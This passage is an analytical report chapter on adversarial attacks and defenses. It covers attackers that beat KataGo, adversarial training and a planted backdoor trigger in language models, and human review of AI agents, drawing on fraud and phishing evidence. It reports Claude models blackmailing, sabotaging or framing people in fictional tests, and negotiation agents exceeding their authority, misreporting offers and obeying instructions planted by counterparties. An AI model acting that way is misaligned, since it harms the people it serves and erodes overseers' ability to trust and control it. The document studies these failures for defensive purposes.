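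Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker through games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, but could not read the network's weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

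The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing, then ran the same kind of attack again and found a different weakness. The second attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million. Human experts learned to win with it unaided, yet the attacker itself loses to amateurs.

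### Patching the known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding practice games that started from positions with cyclic groups on the board. These made up 0.08% of the program's practice games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. But after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that attacker further against the May 2023 network, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

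In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more of this training would work. They trained two attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. One used a new version of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The other used what the researchers called the "gift" attack and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, without forming a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

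Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the network of May 2024, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which built a larger ring of stones and won 75% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Repeating only the old tests would have missed this weakness and made the defense look successful.

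That attacker began as a copy of an earlier one and needed only 293 more GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor. KataGo had used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024, but most of them went into ordinary games, so that total does not measure the compute used for the defense. Still, the comparison suggests that a new attack can be developed with relatively little compute by starting from an old one.

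### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's method requires someone to notice each attack and collect positions from it. Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and defense, starting from the KataGo network that the first cyclic attacker had beaten. They trained the network until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. In its training, the network played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

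Each new network learned to beat every attacker from earlier rounds. It won more than 95% of games against the attacker from the previous round at 256 positions. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the ninth network at 4,096 positions, and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers then trained a separate attacker that had never played any of the intermediate networks. It won 81% of games at 512 positions, using about 5% as much computing power as the defended network. It used a cyclic attack, so nine rounds of training against such attacks had not covered them all.

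The training did help when the network searched more positions. At 4,096 positions, the separate attacker won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. By contrast, the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the original network at higher search settings.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the network to resist them, so a more efficient search would allow many more rounds. The hardened network was also weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 positions, the original network beat it in 66% of games.

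### A different kind of network

In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the cyclic attack, Wu gave a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods. It may have learned a shortcut for counting the empty points around a group that gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases but fails when the group forms a ring.

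To test whether the type of network caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at roughly the level of the best humans when it searched far ahead. An attacker trained against it won 78% of games with another cyclic attack, and the original attacker, which was not trained against it, won 2.5% at a lower search setting. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the weakness, and may not be a cause at all.

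| Defended network | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 KataGo | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
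| Nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares in the last column include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The vision transformer's share is high because the researchers trained that network only briefly.

Later work on network design has not settled whether a better architecture would resist a new attacker. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker, the combined network reduced their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. But the attacker could not adapt in recorded games, and KataGo's patched networks had also done well against existing attacks.

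### Why each patch covered so little

Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the three defenses, suggest why the patches did not produce a general defense. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the shape of the groups inside and outside it, and how close each group is to capture, which makes the number of combinations enormous. Cyclic positions rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so the network learns little about them. An attacker that finds one or two flaws to exploit has no reason to look for others, so training on its games fixes only a few.

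A human amateur who understands the attack can avoid nearly all of its versions, without seeing an example of each combination, by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo's network was trained on many examples but did not learn the general idea that connects them.

The gift attack has a closer parallel in bargaining. The rule against repeating a position affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in the gift positions, although the network receives information about the rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it almost never mattered.

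A threat classifier could learn to ignore evidence about the baseline in the same way. If nearly every training message that sounds threatening is a threat, the wording alone predicts the label. Training then does little to teach the classifier to use a sales forecast showing that Alice's ads would have paid for themselves, even when the developer supplies one.

### From Go to bargaining

Like the attacker in the bargaining games above, the Go attackers could practice without penalty against the exact network they would later face. A threatener would need a copy of the classifier to practice on this scale. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the 293 GPU-days that defeated the May 2024 network would cost about $7,000. That is less than one $10,000 concession, though it assumes the threatener already has last year's attacker.

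But a threatener also needs a much lower success rate than a Go attacker does. An attacker that wins 4% of its Go games has failed, while a threatener whose messages pass 4% of the time spends about $2,900 per success, including penalties, and keeps $7,100 of the $10,000. The cyclic attacker of December 2023 still won 3% of its games after Wu added its positions to the training, and a threatener would profit even at that rate. A company testing a retrained classifier should therefore base its target on the value of a concession and the penalty for being caught, and not stop when most attacks fail.

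Tseng and colleagues attacked networks that stayed fixed while the attacker trained, and they suggest that a defender could keep updating during the attack. They trained one attacker over several months, occasionally replacing its opponent with the latest KataGo network, and it still learned to win. But those updates did not respond to the attacker's games, so a defender that reacted quickly to them might do better.

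They also suggest training methods that expose a program to many different opponents, but a result in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In a two-player game, each finished program eventually lost more than half the time to a new attacker trained against it, whichever training method had produced it.

### What more computing buys each side

Language models may learn more from each attack than a Go network does, and larger ones may learn more than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues studied this with models ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models sorted text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, while automated attacks added text to make them misclassify it.

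Size alone did not reliably protect the models. On the spam task, some models were easier to fool than models one-fiftieth their size. Adversarial training helped at every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

The training also took little compute. In one comparison, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute on each message fooled the spam classifier half the time. After adversarial training that used about as much compute in total as attacking ten messages, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

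However, attackers gained more than defenders when both kept spending. Let *D* be the computing spent on adversarial training and *A* the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Howe and colleagues found that *A* grows roughly as

*A* ∝ *D*<sup>*s*</sup>, with *s* < 1

If *s* were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the computing an attacker needs. The exponent was below 1 at every model size in the study. An attacker needed more computing to match a given amount of training when the model was larger. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it.

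For a threat classifier, which side spends more matters less than whether a threatener's search for a wording that evades it costs more than it brings in. A company that spreads the cost of training over thousands of negotiations can afford to spend four times as much on training to double the cost of that search, if the search then costs more than a concession is worth. The extra training helps least against a threatener who can also spread her costs by reusing one wording on many recipients.

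Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the same data to measure how much adversarial training is needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10%. The amount grew as model size to the power 0.60 (margin of error 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The compute for the model's original training grew faster than that, so adversarial training took a shrinking share of the total. This is consistent with the finding that attackers gain more from extra compute, because Canale measured the training needed to reach a fixed target and did not examine what happens when the attacker responds with more compute.

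Both results depend on training against attacks similar to those the model will face. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added text at the end of a message. When new attacks added the text slightly before the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Canale reports an even sharper contrast from a separate experiment. He planted a hidden trigger that made models of five sizes misbehave whenever it appeared. Training that included the trigger removed the behavior within 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without the trigger left the behavior in place at four of the five sizes.

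### Learning the concept or the examples

A Go network learns only from positions and results, but a developer can also give a language model the reason for each answer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training with and without such reasons at Anthropic. They used fictional tests in which a Claude model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

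The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced very similar temptations and did not give in. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then had a model write new responses under instructions that encouraged it to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses showed the same behavior but also explained the reasons for it. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

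These examples still closely resembled the test, so the researchers also ran automated audits of a wider range of misbehavior to see whether the model had improved more generally. Training on cases close to the test did not reduce misconduct in these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

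Conversations that looked quite unlike the test worked better. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. They matched the improvement from the close-match data with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on the audits. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct in the test rose to 19%.

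A developer could apply the same method to threats by training the classifier on explanations as well as labels. Each explanation would identify the baseline and compare it with where refusing would leave the recipient. Other examples could show the model advising a businessperson on whether a supplier's message is a threat.

But Kutasov and colleagues changed how a model behaves, whereas a threat classifier has to judge what someone else would have done. Claude had all the facts it needed to see that blackmail was wrong, while a classifier that reads only Alice's message lacks the information to determine whether her ads would be profitable. Nobody in the experiment searched for scenarios that would still make the trained model misbehave, so the results do not show how long the benefit would last against an adaptive counterparty.

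The developer can use the two versions of Alice's story to test whether a classifier has learned the concept. The classifier gets the same message twice, once with records showing that the $100 of ads would bring in no sales and once with records showing that they would bring in $150. Its label should change from threat to offer. A classifier that has learned only the wording will give the same answer both times, however many disguised threats it was trained on. The developer should also leave whole kinds of threat out of the training, such as those about late deliveries, and have a new attacker search for wordings of those threats that the classifier misses.

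Training on close matches still has a use. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. A company that discovers a threatener reusing one wording has such a problem, but it should not take a better score on that wording as evidence of how the classifier handles others.

### Honest offers that sound like threats

Every opponent in Go is trying to win, so resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. In bargaining, some counterparties are honest, and the disguised threats that a search finds will resemble honest but hard bargaining, with short deadlines, final prices and plain statements about what happens if talks fail. A classifier trained on many such threats may learn to flag this style even when the counterparty is honest.

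In the first section's table, 100 threats arrive among 9,900 honest offers. Suppose adversarial training raises the share of threats caught from 95% to 99%, but also the share of honest offers flagged from 2% to 3%. The agent catches 4 more threats and loses 99 more deals, or about 25 deals for each additional threat caught. If hard bargainers send 5% of the honest offers and all the new false alarms fall on them, one in five of their offers will be newly flagged.

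This calculation understates the benefit if a threatener would otherwise have found one of the missed wordings and used it many times. It also assumes a rise in false alarms that careful training may avoid. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. That finding may not carry over to threats, because a threat and an honest offer can be identical apart from the baseline, whereas spam and legitimate email differ in many ways.

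The developer can use the inner search to find honest offers that the classifier flags as well as threats that it misses. The training data would then pair each disguised threat with an honest message that has the same deadline and tone. Canale recommends that every safety target also limit how often a model may refuse harmless requests, so that it cannot meet the target by refusing everything. A threat classifier should have a separate limit on how often it flags honest hard bargaining, because an average over all honest offers would hide those errors.

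### When the search changes the label

The formula for adversarial training gives every rewording *x*′ the same label as the original message *x*, which is reasonable for spam with a few extra words at the end. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that the label could not change, and checked a sample of messages by hand for the others. But rewording a threat can turn it into an offer. A search that starts from "Leave the market or I will run negative ads" may add that the ads are already booked and will be profitable. If the developer treats that claim as a fact, the new message is an offer and the classifier is right to pass it, but the formula still labels it a threat.

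The search makes such errors more common in the training data because it selects messages on which the classifier and the label disagree. Suppose it produces 1,000 rewordings, of which 50 have become offers, and the classifier passes 90% of those offers and 2% of the 950 real threats. The search then reports 64 misses, but 45 of them, or 70%, are mislabeled offers. If training reduces the rate of real misses to 0.5%, about 90% of the reported misses will be mislabeled. Continuing to train without checking the labels therefore does more harm as the classifier improves.

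Checking is hardest where people disagree about the baseline. When the supplier ships late for three months and then offers punctual delivery for a fee, one labeler may use the late deliveries as the baseline, while another uses the punctual deliveries that came before them. If both labels are in the training data, the classifier learns no consistent rule. If the developer always chooses one, the classifier will confidently apply that choice to cases that reasonable people would dispute. The developer should write down which baseline applies and why, and either leave the remaining disputed cases out of training or teach the classifier to abstain on them.

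A developer can prevent many wrong labels by writing the facts of each case before the message. These facts include what the sender would have done without the negotiation, which determines the label, and the search may change only the wording. But a threatener who lies about what they would have done can send exactly the same text as an honest supplier explaining their position. A classifier trained to flag that text would wrongly flag every honest supplier who gives the same reason. The training examples need to include the order, booking or delivery record that distinguishes the two, and the classifier needs the same kind of evidence when it is in use.

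## Human review: what fraud and phishing show

A trained classifier still needs an order, booking or delivery record to tell a disguised threat from an honest offer with the same wording. A person can get that record, so a company can make human review the last stage, after any slower model the agent escalates to. Few researchers have tested people on disguised threats, but employees and bank staff face a similar task when they decide whether an email or payment request is genuine.

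### What a person can find out

A reviewer who reads Alice's message about negative ads can phone the advertising agency and ask when she booked the campaign. If a supplier says another customer wants a delivery slot, the reviewer can call that customer. Such calls help establish the baseline. A reviewer can also bring in a lawyer, complain to the counterparty's managers or warn other companies, all of which raise the penalty for an attempt that is caught.

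In April 2025, two customers of a British bank who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work returned to the bank to pay another £15,000. The payment alone would have looked like an ordinary bill, but the roofers had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two people in the van on suspicion of fraud.

The case comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The bank was following the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to recognize warning signs and alert the police. In 2025 the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and by UK Finance's count it prevented the theft of £58.8 million, or nearly £4,900 per call.

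Even one arrest for every 88 calls can deter fraudsters. If being arrested is as bad for a fraudster as losing $10,000, this rate adds about $113 to the expected penalty for each attempt that staff report. In the running example, where 1% of attempts pass, a penalty of $81 is enough to make searching unprofitable. The threat of arrest is weaker for a counterparty who negotiates by email from another country.

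### Do people catch what models miss?

Leading language models share many of their errors, so a person might catch a threat that they all miss. Some of the earlier results suggest this. Most people would dismiss the invented treaties that cost GPT-5 money in the coffee market, and a human amateur who understands the cyclic attack in Go can avoid nearly all versions of it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and either the user approves each command or a classifier checks it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic's classifier judged the same commands.

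| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They caught only 6, so they did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed. Giving the testers a veto as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

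Anthropic sells the product, and the test conditions made it hard for the testers to notice danger. They were busy with a coding task on projects that weren't their own, and nobody had told them to look for danger. A reviewer whose only job is to examine doubtful messages should do better. The testers also had little information beyond the text of the request, whereas a reviewer's main advantage in bargaining is the ability to find out more. The result is a good reason not to have a person merely reread a message that a classifier has already passed, but it is little evidence of how well a person who investigates would do.

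### Approval fatigue

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve things constantly stop paying close attention.

In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the requests are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, yet the difference suggests that people think harder about an occasional question with visible consequences than about repeated requests to run commands.

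*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. The study covered only failures, so these counts don't show how often approval works. They do suggest that a reviewer should see the contract, past dealings and what the company stands to lose, as well as the wording of a proposal.

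Letting people write rules in advance does not necessarily help, and a rule gives little protection if it ends by asking for another quick decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. User-written rules about consequences such as spending or deleting blocked fewer of these actions than approving each action separately or leaving the decision to a model. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions as they came up.

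Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely these people checked an agent depended partly on how much they trusted it and how much time they had. In a negotiation, a threatener can influence both by making a few fair deals first and then setting a short deadline.

The researchers also recommend letting users choose whether to refuse one action or a whole approach. Reviewers of threats need the same choice. If a reviewer can refuse only a single message, the threatener can reword it and try again, perhaps with a different reviewer. A refusal that covers every demand backed by the same harm would prevent this.

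### A trial of phishing training

The best evidence on whether training could reduce these mistakes among reviewers concerns phishing, in which a deceptive email persuades someone to click a link or give up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten.

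The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, the link led to a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise. The page gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more:

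| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, trained (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Suppose reviewers let threats through as often as employees clicked on phishing emails. At a typical rate of 10%, the threatener in the running example would spend $1,100 per success. Training that cut the rate by 1.7 percentage points would raise the cost per success to about $1,350. A message as effective as the one about vacation policy would lower it to about $290.

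Ho and colleagues found two reasons for the small effect. Only people who clicked received any training, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who did not. The people who completed one may have been more careful to begin with, but completing a static page brought no such improvement, which suggests the exercise itself helped. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

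Repeated emails also caught more employees. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. A company therefore can't identify a few gullible employees and assume that the rest are safe.

The hospital employees were reading email between other tasks, and clicking a link takes only a second. A reviewer with ten minutes and a reason to be suspicious should make fewer errors, so the trial's percentages do not carry over to threats. The trial is better evidence that the sender's choice of wording affects the result more than brief staff training does.

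### Losses to impersonation

Payment fraud by impersonation is closer to a disguised threat, because the victim reads a request for money and decides whether to comply. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, often from a hacked email account, and asks an employee to send a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this fraud, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. People who impersonated government officials took another $798 million.

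British losses to impersonation have fallen, while losses to some other scams have risen:

| Scam | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| False invoices and changed bank details | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Posing as a chief executive | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Goods that never arrive | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Fake investments | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |

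UK Finance thinks police and bank impersonation probably fell because its members' campaigns, and warnings during the payment process, taught customers how banks behave. The apparent conflict with the phishing trial may come from a difference in what people are taught. A customer who knows that no bank asks people to move money to a "safe account" has a simple rule to follow, while most phishing training relies on people noticing subtle clues. UK Finance's explanation is still uncertain, because there was no control group and the banks have an interest in crediting their own work.

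Losses from scams in which victims authorized the payment rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. This fits with criminals shifting from impersonation to scams in which the victim wants to buy something. A company that gets better at catching threats may likewise receive more misleading offers.

### Why a required call can work

A call-back check is a rule that nobody may pay a new account, or change a supplier's bank details, until someone has phoned the supplier to confirm. The caller has to use a number from the company's own records, because replying to the email that made the request, or calling a number in it, might only reach the criminal.

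An employee's judgment can fail when a message is convincing, and the criminal writes the message. Calling the supplier works however the message is worded, because the real supplier will say that its bank details haven't changed. The call also works when the message looks ordinary, since the employee doesn't need to suspect anything. A rule that covers everyone makes it easier to question a request from the boss, because calling back is not an accusation.

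The official figures don't show how often these calls work, because UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money and so leaves out frauds that a call prevented. The main weakness is probably that employees can be persuaded to skip the call. Suppose a call exposes 98% of frauds. If employees always call, 2% of frauds succeed. If messages about an urgent deal persuade them to skip one call in ten, nearly 12% succeed.

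Software can close this gap by holding the payment until a second employee records the result of the call. Bank transfers make up 86% of reported transactions in business email compromise, so they are an obvious place for a company to put the hold. A bargaining agent's software could hold a deal in the same way.

The call itself is less useful for reviewing threats, because it confirms who sent a message, and a threatener usually has no reason to hide her identity. To check the baseline, a reviewer has to ask someone who gains nothing from the answer, such as Alice's advertising agency.

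Whenever a message mentions a loss that would follow a refusal, a company could require a reviewer to write down what would have happened without the message and find one piece of outside evidence for it. If no evidence turned up before the deadline, the agent would refuse. The company would lose some honest deals this way, because a supplier who privately intended to raise prices may have nothing in writing to prove it. The requirement also wouldn't settle cases where people disagree about which baseline to use.

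### Persuasive messages and misleading summaries

Language models let a threatener write and revise messages for a human reviewer as easily as for a classifier. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. These figures show that criminals use AI successfully, but not that it persuades people better than a human writer would. Victims may not realize that AI was used, and criminals may use it mostly in scams that already caused large losses.

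Human reviewers have one advantage over a classifier because nobody can copy them. A threatener can't privately test a thousand messages on the reviewer she will face. But she can test them on other people, and the email about vacation policy worked on almost a third of nearly 18,000 recipients.

The agent can also mislead its own reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read a list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

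Some of an agent's summaries of a negotiation will be wrong. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that bargained for a simulated user. In 27% of episodes, one model asked the user to approve an amount that the other side had not offered. The other models did this in at most 7% of episodes. When counterparties planted an instruction in a message, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of episodes. None of these instructions concerned summaries, but an agent that hands over a passport number when told to might also follow an instruction to describe a threat as a routine notice. The reviewer should therefore see the original message, along with terms that ordinary software has copied from it.

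### How a counterparty can summon a reviewer

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, also shows how the other side can influence when an agent asks for help. In one scenario, Ethan owes a hospital $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. The hospital can make the agent interrupt Ethan by offering an amount in the middle range, and could do so several times with slightly different offers.

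In some episodes, an institution stonewalled by claiming that its offer was final and, falsely, that the agent had nobody to appeal to. The models asked for a supervisor or another form of escalation in 56% of these episodes, with a range from 7% to 75%. These appeals went to the institution, not to the models' own user. Liu gives no escalation rate for other tactics, so the figure does not measure how much stonewalling increased escalation. A simple program with a rule to escalate whenever it was told that an offer was final did so every time. If an agent had the same rule for calling its own reviewer, a counterparty could summon the reviewer at will by saying that its offer was final.

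Agents also fail to ask when they should. The models exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of episodes by accepting a deal or sharing a document without the approval they needed. Liu tested a software check on such steps with one model, and it cut the rate from 12% to 2%. The check did not cover the model's messages, so it did not stop the model from revealing private information in them.

### What a full queue costs

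Reviewing a message costs far more than sending one. If a counterparty can send doubtful messages for two cents each, 1,000 of them cost $20. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, that is about $8,300, so each dollar the sender spends would cost the company more than $400. Two reviewers working eight hours a day would need over ten days, longer than many honest offers stay open.

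The extra cases also make real threats harder to notice. In the first section's table, the classifier flags 293 messages, of which 95 are threats. Adding 1,000 harmless messages to the queue lowers the share of threats from about a third to 7%. Reviewers would then spend most of their time clearing honest offers, and would get into the habit of approving messages.

If the company allowed each counterparty only five open cases, a sender would need 200 identities to submit 1,000 messages at once. If each identity cost $50 to set up, the flood would cost the sender $10,000, more than it would cost the company. The limit should be higher for a large supplier with many contracts, or the company will delay its best partners.

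A fee of about $8.30 per reviewed message would cover the reviewer's time but would hardly discourage a threatener, because it would raise the cost of the search in the running example only from $11,900 to about $12,700. The 198 honest counterparties whom the classifier flags by mistake would also pay the fee, about $1,650 in total. The company could refund anyone whose message turned out to be an honest offer, but a flooder could also get refunds by sending awkwardly worded honest offers. Refunding only the first few cases each month would spare most small suppliers the fee while still making a flooder pay.

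Reviewers can also take the cases with the highest stakes first. The company should estimate the stakes from its own contracts and records, because a flooder can mention enormous losses in every message to move up the queue. Threateners may respond by keeping each demand small. Romance scammers already work this way. Their victims made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, and UK Finance notes that the first ones are usually small. Adding up a counterparty's demands over the past year would bring a series of small ones to a reviewer's attention.
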